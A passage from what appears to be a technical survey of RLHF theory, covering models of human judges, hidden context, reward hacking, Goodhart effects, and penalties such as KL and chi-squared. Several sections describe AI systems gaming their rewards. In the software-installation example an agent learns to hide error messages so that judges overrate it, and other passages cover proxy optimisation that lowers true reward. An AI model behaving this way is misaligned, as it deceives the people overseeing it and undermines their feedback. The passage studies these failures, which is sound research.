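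The choice of model also affected the learned policies. Both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on a large share of the data, but with small samples the regret model did so more often. It did so even though the researchers had collected extra comparisons chosen to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them. However, the experiment used one simple game, and the subjects had learned its true reward beforehand. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in a field they don't know.

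For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the two models make the same predictions, since both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. The difference matters for agents whose work people judge partway through, and possibly for conversations that continue.

Regret also assumes that the agent will act perfectly afterwards. If a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland, the cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the best policy in the regret model with the policy that the judge believes the agent will follow after training. They argue that the ideal belief is the one whose resulting judgements produce the best policy that training can reach.

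They also bound the cost of a wrong belief. Let $\delta$ be the judge's error, compared with the ideal belief, about the value of one action in one state. Then

$$J(\pi_\delta)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*_{\text{post}})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi_\delta$ is the policy trained on this judge's choices, and $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ is the best policy that any set of answers to the same comparisons could produce. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 1 could cost up to 100, so the protection is weak. The proof also assumes that judges make no random mistakes, that each comparison covers a single step, and that the policy stores a separate action for every state and obeys every recorded preference. Language models do not work this way.

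In a simulated grid with a cliff, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the artificial judge thought it did. Results were best in three of four cases when the judge's belief was correct. They then asked people to compare pairs of simulated driving videos, one faster and one more cautious, both legal. Some participants had first seen the car drive well and others had seen it crash. After exclusions, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen the car drive well ($p=0.015$), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video beforehand. The study supports the claim that beliefs about an agent can change people's judgements of it, but it does not show how wrong labellers'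 beliefs usually are.

### One reward for people who disagree

All these models describe a single judge with fixed habits. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argued that models of human feedback should instead be personal, contextual and dynamic, because judges differ, circumstances affect them, and they change as they interact with a system. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the reward model leaves such things out. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made the judgement, which instructions they had, or what mood they were in.

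Suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone always chooses the response they value more. As with Casper and colleagues' inattentive evaluator, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward for A is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. But A's average value is $0.6\times1=0.6$, and B's is $0.4\times10=4$. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ will produce A about 58 times as often as B.

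No algorithm could solve this from comparisons alone. If the minority valued B at 1 instead of 10, everyone would still make the same choices, but B's average value would be 0.4 and A should rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any algorithm that learns only from such comparisons, there is a population for which it gets the order of average values wrong.

They also find that the usual method instead learns a reward that ranks responses by their Borda count, if people compare all pairs equally often and data are unlimited. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the others. Ranking by Borda count is an old voting rule that amounts to a majority vote when there are two responses, but with more it can rank one response above another that a majority prefers. The table below adds a third response, C, to the two above.

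| Response | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| C | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | 20% |

B now ranks first because it beats C every time, even though 60% of people still prefer A to B. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses people compared. Judges can also gain by lying. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's share would fall to 40% and A, which they prefer to B, would come first.

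Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking and the ranking by average value agree when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response, under mild conditions on that distribution. This agreement fails when a response matters far more to some people than to others. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for students from low-income families. Training on users' preferences would make the chatbot mention the grants less, greatly harming the few who need them.

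Average value isn't always the better standard, though. It gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. It also requires measuring different people's gains on a common scale.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The judge may also lack information. A person who rates a software agent may see its final report and a log, but not everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges by the average return (total reward) under that belief. Let $G$ be the true return and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return the judge expects given what they saw. Standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and trains the policy to maximise it.

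A policy can then look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues define two errors for each course of events,

$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}}),$$

which measure how much the judge overestimates or underestimates it. Write $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for their averages under a policy, $J$ for its average true return, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent return. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy shows

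- **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so that it looks better while judges overestimate it more;
- **overjustification** if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$, so that it gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these when compared with any policy that is optimal but doesn't look it. By definition, $J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$. Replacing the truly best policy with the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the difference grows, which means that $\bar E^+$ has risen or $\bar E^-$ has fallen. The definitions concern only returns and judges' estimates, so a policy can meet them without any intention to deceive.

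Their main example is an agent that installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose that an installation works half the time and is then worth 6. A visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −6 because the user does not know that anything is broken. Installing openly is worth $(6-4)/2=1$ on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth $(6-6)/2=0$. Suppose also that a judge who finds no message in the log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. The judge values the silent log at −1.2, so hiding errors appears to be worth $(6-1.2)/2=2.4$, and training would teach the agent to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, and it appears better than installing openly as long as the judge thinks the chance that a silent log means a hidden failure is below two in three.

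More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of text the user doesn't want. If the judge suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, training rewards the agent for producing the long log, a failure called overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They tested both examples by training small agents with an artificial judge, and the agents changed behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. Their argument also applies to DPO, because judges still see the same information when there is no separate reward model. Whether real people are misled in this way has to be tested with human judges.

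### Proposed repairs and what they assume

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible values for each response in place of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ suggests that something outside the data affects how people value the response.

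They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The training data did not show which labels were which. When the model was trained on the mixed data, it attributed 53% of the variation in value to the responses themselves, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower figure indicated that the data was mixed. The researchers also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For a version that outputs a distribution over fixed values, the rate was 32.1% when responses were scored by their average. When the researchers instead scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, and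 accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They did not train a chatbot on these scores.

The method assumes a form for the distribution and treats the values of A and B as independent, although the same person supplies both. It also can't recover average values, because a minority makes the same choices whether it values B at 10 or at 1. Scoring by the worst case treats disagreement as a sign of danger, which makes sense for harmful answers but could suppress the advice about Pell Grants even further.

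Another approach is to improve the model of the judge. If researchers knew what a judge believes after each observation, they could fit a reward that explains the judge's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this can still leave the reward ambiguous. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the judge's choices can't determine a separate value for each of those two outcomes. Accounting for the judge's beliefs produced the optimal policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

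*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes events by their features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because people do not hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. The true value of an event is the sum of its features, weighted by how much the judge cares about each. The judge's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the features the judge believes are present. If a judge wrongly believes the hand has grasped the ball and praises the robot, researchers who know this can credit the praise to grasping. To use this method, researchers must know what the judge believed, and those beliefs must vary enough for them to work out each feature's weight. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent the beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

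Researchers can also change what labellers know. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's limits and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. This assumes that labellers can understand the information and that developers can predict how capable the agent will be.

Richer feedback can supply what comparisons leave out. If people gave numerical scores, ordinary regression would recover the average values of 0.6 and 4 in the example above. But the scores would have to mean the same thing to everyone, and Ziegler and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because people scored inconsistently. Comparing gambles also reveals strength of preference. Someone who prefers a 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of nothing to a certain A values B more than five times as much as A, provided they weigh chances by expected value. Comparing gambles still does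 not put different people's preferences on one scale.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if each one rules out rewards that the other allows. Most sources they examined leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest collecting data in several. When judges cannot see everything the system does, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing judgements that are easy to collect with a smaller number based on full observation. This assumes that someone can observe and understand everything relevant. Judges could also question the system about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to get reliable answers.

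### What such proofs can settle

The impossibility proof shows that researchers cannot learn whether the minority values B at 1 or at 10 by using a larger reward model or collecting a million more labels, so they need not try. However, the proof requires only one population for which learning fails, so it doesn't show how common such populations are. To find out, researchers have to measure how strongly people feel about real responses.

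Proofs that a reward is identifiable depend more heavily on their assumptions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to follow the assumed process exactly, and their results require unlimited data. Even if comparisons could in principle determine the right reward, a model fitted to a finite number of them will contain errors. The harm those errors do depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against the model.

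## Theory: what optimisation does to an imperfect reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues warn in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a reward model accurate on its training data can still produce bad behaviour, because optimisation changes which responses it has to score.

### Small average error, large regret

Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned reward, and $D$ the distribution of responses in the data. The average error is $\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}|\hat r(y)-r(y)|$. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best available policy. In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But they also showed that for any fixed average error, some data distributions allow a policy that is optimal for the learned reward to have large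 regret.

When the policy gives a single answer, a short calculation shows why both are true. Let $d_{\min}$ be the probability of the rarest response under $D$. The error on any one response is at most $\varepsilon/d_{\min}$, since a larger one would push the average above $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the learned reward overrates the policy it selects by this much and underrates the best policy by the same amount, so

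$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{d_{\min}}.$$

If the data distribution is fixed, reducing $\varepsilon$ far enough makes the regret as small as we like, but this doesn't help much for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most about $10^{-470}$, and the average error would have to be even smaller.

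One badly overrated class of responses is enough to produce the second result. Suppose ordinary responses have a true and a learned reward of 1. A rare class, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand responses, has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 10. The average error under the reference policy is $0.001\times10=0.01$, which would look excellent in a test. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward produces only the rare class, so it gets a true reward of 0 when it could have got 1.

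The KL penalty changes this. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the probability of the rare class becomes

$$p=\frac{0.001\,e^{10/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{10/\beta}+0.999\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which is about 0.89 at $\beta=1$ and 0.08 at $\beta=2$. Doubling the penalty raises the average true reward from 0.11 to 0.92.

In general, if the learned reward varies over a range $R$, the optimal policy makes no response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. If the data came from the reference policy, the average error under the trained policy is therefore at most $e^{R/\beta}\varepsilon$. In the example $R=9$, so at $\beta=2$ the bound is $90\times0.01=0.90$, close to the actual value of 0.83. At $\beta=1$ the bound is 81, which is useless because no error exceeds 10.

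A penalty that is strong enough for one pattern of errors can be too weak for another with the same average. If the rare class is half as common and has a learned reward of 20, the average error is still 0.01, but the probability of the rare class at $\beta=2$ rises from 0.08 to 0.87. A developer therefore can't use the average error to determine which $\beta$ is safe. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting of responses. He finds that this reweighting improves outcomes when the learned reward matches true quality and can amplify the mismatch when it does not.

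### When a proxy cannot be hacked

One response to this problem is to look for proxies that are safe however hard the policy is optimised. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Formally, a true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

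$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is again expected total reward. The definition allows ties, so a proxy may ignore a difference that matters as long as it never reverses one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans or skips each room. It can also be safe for a proxy to ignore differences in the rooms' values. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each never reverses the owner's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy does reverse the ranking, because it places cleaning the attic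 and the bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen scores them 0.5 and 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

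Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the policy set includes all random policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy as the true reward does or give all policies the same value. This is because expected reward is linear, so the value of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their values. Suppose the true reward and the proxy have the same best and worst policies, and a third policy is as good as an 80:20 mixture of best and worst by the true reward, but only as good as a 60:40 mixture by the proxy. A 70:30 mixture is then worse than the third policy by the true reward and better by the proxy. To rule out such reversals, every policy must sit at the same point between worst and best under both rewards.

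Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because each of these sets still contains a continuous range of policies. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is unhackable even though it isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. A developer who uses a reward model to choose among ten finished systems is choosing from a finite set, though the theorem does not guarantee that the developer's own reward model is such a proxy.

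Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using reward learning to produce a policy, then having someone check that policy before release. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if some policy does badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even if training would never find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice.

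### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Knowing that a proxy is hackable is not enough to predict when optimising it will start to do harm. In many cases, optimising a proxy helps at first and hurts later. People often describe this pattern with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and any reward function is a direction in the space containing that shape. The smaller the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, the more closely the two rewards agree.

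The same thing happens in a simpler case, where an agent has one hour to improve a report's accuracy and polish. A unit of accuracy takes an hour and a unit of polish takes half an hour. The true reward is the amount of accuracy, and the proxy is accuracy plus polish, so the angle between them is 45°. Starting from zero, the steepest way to increase the proxy is to raise both quantities equally. Both rewards rise until the hour runs out at two-thirds of a unit of each, when the true reward is 0.67 and the proxy is 1.33. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by giving up accuracy for polish, which lowers the true reward. It ends with two units of polish and no accuracy, so the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.

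Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example this threshold is $\sin 45^\circ\times\sqrt2=1$. The agent gains 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so training stops at the end of the first, at two-thirds of a unit of each, where accuracy is highest.

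The rule doesn't identify the true reward, though. If the true reward counted only polish, it would also be at 45° to the proxy, but stopping would hold it at 0.67 when it could have reached 2. In tests on small simulated environments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The researchers built the proxies by blending pairs of random reward functions, so this figure is not an estimate for reward models trained on people's choices. The rule also needs an upper limit on $\theta$, estimated from judgements of the true reward, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low.

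### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantee for the KL penalty weakened as the range of the learned reward grew. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where the reward model can overrate a response by any amount. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if $e^{tx}P(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $t>0$.

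Their main theorem concerns a proxy that is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Some policies then have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build one, choose a high score $t$ and raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score, at a cost in KL divergence of about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

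Take $c=1$ and suppose that $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and below 0.0001 nats at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, it is about 1 nat at both values of $t$, because scores above $t$ become rare much faster as $t$ grows. With heavy tails, the policy can behave normally at least 99.9% of the time and get nearly all its extra reward from a few vastly overrated responses.

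Such a policy has a true reward close to the reference policy's, provided that the true reward has light tails. "Catastrophic" here means that all the optimisation was wasted, not that the result is a disaster. Training won't necessarily find one of these policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence and the reward will both keep growing. But the result shows that a small KL divergence is no evidence that the true reward is rising along with the learned one.

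If the error instead has light tails and is independent of the true reward, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true reward itself has light tails and no upper bound. This result can fail without independence. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right about responses whose true reward is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre responses in between, its errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed, but their size depends on the true reward, and the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore can't push the average true reward above about 1.

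Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 chatbot responses with one of them. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random text. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible text, and light-tailed scores do not prove that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimisation found in experiments, where the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls, to dependence between error and quality.

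Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can also distort the goal. A capped reward would give a trading system no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that compares policies with a realistic reference policy. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts essentially this definition and calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

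A reward model can have a low average error and still correlate badly with the true reward. In the example with the rare class, the average error was only 0.01, but the correlation was −1, because the only difference between responses was the one the model got wrong. Suppose instead that half of the ordinary responses are worth 0 and half are worth 2, that the reward model scores them all correctly, and that the rare class is unchanged. The correlation is now 0.95, but the policy that maximises the proxy still produces only the rare class. As the KL penalty is weakened, the average true reward rises from 1.00 under the reference policy to 1.35 at $\beta=2$, then falls to 0.28 at $\beta=1$.

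Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward that any policy gains over the reference policy. Write $\Delta J$ and $\Delta\hat J$ for the gains in true and proxy reward, $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and $\rho$ for their correlation. Then

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta\hat J}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-1\right],$$

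where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the frequencies with which the trained and reference policies visit each state and action. In the example, a policy that produces only the responses worth 2 has a $\chi^2$ of about 1, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.68. (The actual gain is 1.00.) A policy that produces only the rare class has a $\chi^2$ of 999. Its proxy gain is enormous, but the bound is −1.00, which is almost exactly what it loses.

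The bound is a reason to penalise $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ instead of KL divergence. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so a policy that moves entirely to the rare class has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats, but a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of about 32. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states that two policies reach, not just their choices in each state, because small changes in behaviour can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

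They tested the penalties in several simulations. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Values for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
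| $\chi^2$ on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Comparing states made a large difference for glucose control. For the chatbot, the advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL was 0.13, which is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence for changing current practice there. A larger reward model also stood in for the chatbot's true reward. The table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer could not measure true reward so easily. The bound has a similar limitation, because calculating $\rho$ requires a sample of trustworthy judgements.

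### Pessimism, regret and discounting

These penalties all depend on the policy's distance from its starting point. Another approach uses the reward model's uncertainty. Suppose response A beat a baseline in 750 of 1,000 comparisons, and response B beat it in their only comparison. Maximum likelihood gives A a reward gap of 1.10 over the baseline and B an infinite one. A pessimistic method scores each response by the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data. With 95% confidence, A's gap is at least about 0.98, while B's could be as low as −2.9, so the method chooses A.

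*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that pessimism can make a permanent difference. In its example, people compare one pair of actions many times and another pair only once. Training on the maximum-likelihood reward keeps an expected loss of more than 0.1 however often people compare the first pair, because the single comparison of the second pair can make the reward estimate wrong. With pessimism, the loss shrinks towards zero. This guarantee depends on coverage, which means having enough information from the comparisons about the actions a good policy would take. With good coverage, the policy can avoid poorly tested responses without giving up much, but it will also avoid the best responses if nobody ever compared them.

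Pessimism can also be excessive. Let the learned rewards of two responses be 1.0 and 0.6, and suppose the true rewards could differ from them by a total of 1. A standard robust method, which maximises the reward in the worst case, gives each response a probability of 50% and ignores the fact that one scored higher. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise the worst-case regret instead. For a possible total error $\delta$, they choose the probabilities $\pi_i$ that minimise

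$$\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

In the example, this gives the higher-scoring response 70%. If $\delta$ is 0.4 or less, that response gets 100%, and as $\delta$ grows, the split approaches 50:50.

For language models, Wang and colleagues turn this into a bonus added to the reward of sampled responses. A separate reward model gave their method a best score of 1.43 during training, compared with 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for a variant of PPO that compares responses within a group, and 0.79 for the standard robust method. This supports their claim that ordinary pessimism can reduce performance too much, although the comparison uses only one benchmark and relies on another model's scores.

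Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward wherever several value estimates disagree or human scores vary widely. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot control, but the human scores were simulated by three artificial annotators. Singha proves that learning converges to a single solution, but to connect that solution with the true reward, he assumes that the reward model's error is bounded by a function that increases with the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails when people agree with one another but are all wrong, like the labellers who preferred copied summaries.

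### Can better optimisation end in catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause something much worse than poor performance at its task. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. In their model, the agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Nothing penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy, and nobody corrects the objective along the way.

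Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by reference to two hypothetical agents. The first acts without any information about the world or its designer's wishes, so it achieves little but also does little harm. The second understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, and it might rearrange the world to suit that reward. They assume that the second agent does far worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid. Random changes to the code would probably do little harm, because getting a change accepted takes skill.

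Marklund and colleagues then consider how much information the designer must give the agent. If the designer describes the true reward $r^*$ in a message of $k$ bits and the agent builds the proxy $\hat r$ from that message alone, then $k\ge I(r^*;\hat r)$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. They give conditions under which a safe proxy would need an impractically long message. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

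For comparison, a ranking of nine responses contains at most $\log_2 9!$, or about 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain at most about 610,000 bits. A reward model also starts with what a language model has learned about people from its training text, and the message in the theorem would have to include that too, so it is hard to tell how far any real reward model falls short.

The model's other assumptions matter at least as much. Its agent pursues distant outcomes with near-perfect knowledge and no limit on optimisation. A chatbot's reward model, by contrast, scores the answer itself, and training keeps the chatbot near a reference policy. The argument applies more directly to autonomous agents rewarded for results, but its strength there depends on whether the model is right that most outcomes are close to worthless for people.

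### From worst cases to actual training

The worst-case results matter more in practice than such results usually do. In most engineering, a rare combination of errors is unlikely to occur, but optimisation favours the responses that the reward model overrates.

But PPO learns only from responses that the policy produces, so it can't exploit an error until the policy samples it. In a run of two million samples, like the longest that Ziegler and colleagues describe, a class of responses with a probability of 0.001 would appear about 2,000 times even if the policy never changed. An isolated response with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would almost certainly never appear, however high its learned reward. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't account for sampling, so it overstates the danger from isolated errors. It is a better guide to errors that a policy can approach gradually. If a reward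 model slightly overrates length or flattery, each small step in that direction increases the reward and makes the next step more likely to be sampled.

The proofs also don't establish how large these errors are in real reward models. They do show what to measure: the error on responses from the trained policy, the size of the largest overestimates, whether errors depend on response quality, and how well the comparisons cover good behaviour. A score on held-out comparisons from the original data doesn't reliably measure any of the first three. Measuring them requires comparing the learned reward with the true reward, which researchers can do by designing experiments in which they know the true reward.

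## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To compare a learned reward with the true one, researchers choose the true reward themselves. They take a task with a known score, such as a video game, and write a program that picks whichever of two clips of play earned more points. They train a reward model on the program's choices, then use that model to train a policy that has no access to the score. They can then check the policy's actual score.

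This design removes the first of the four steps at which intention can be lost, because the program is built to choose according to the true reward. If the policy still does badly, the fault lies in the reward model, the optimisation or the policy's learning. Researchers usually also train a second policy directly on the true reward to check that the task itself is not too hard.

### Games and simulated robots

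Christiano and colleagues used this design in 2017 on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons by the program worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, and training with 1,400 worked slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to a high reward. With 3,300 comparisons on the Atari games, the policy matched or came close to training on the true reward in *Beamrider* and *Pong*, but never caught up in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*.

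The researchers also ran the tasks with human contractors instead of the program. On most of the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. In the driving game *Enduro*, training on human comparisons beat training on the true score. Agents rarely overtake another car by chance, so the score gave them little to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

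One variation, in which the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, failed badly. The *Pong* agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons showed only a beginner's play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that those comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

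Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents in nine games, first to imitate recordings of an expert player and then on up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They plotted the learned reward against the true reward over many stretches of play, where perfect agreement would put every point on a straight line. When the program supplied the comparisons, the two rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, and better over stretches of 1,000 steps than over stretches of 25. When people supplied them, the rewards did not agree in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Pong*.

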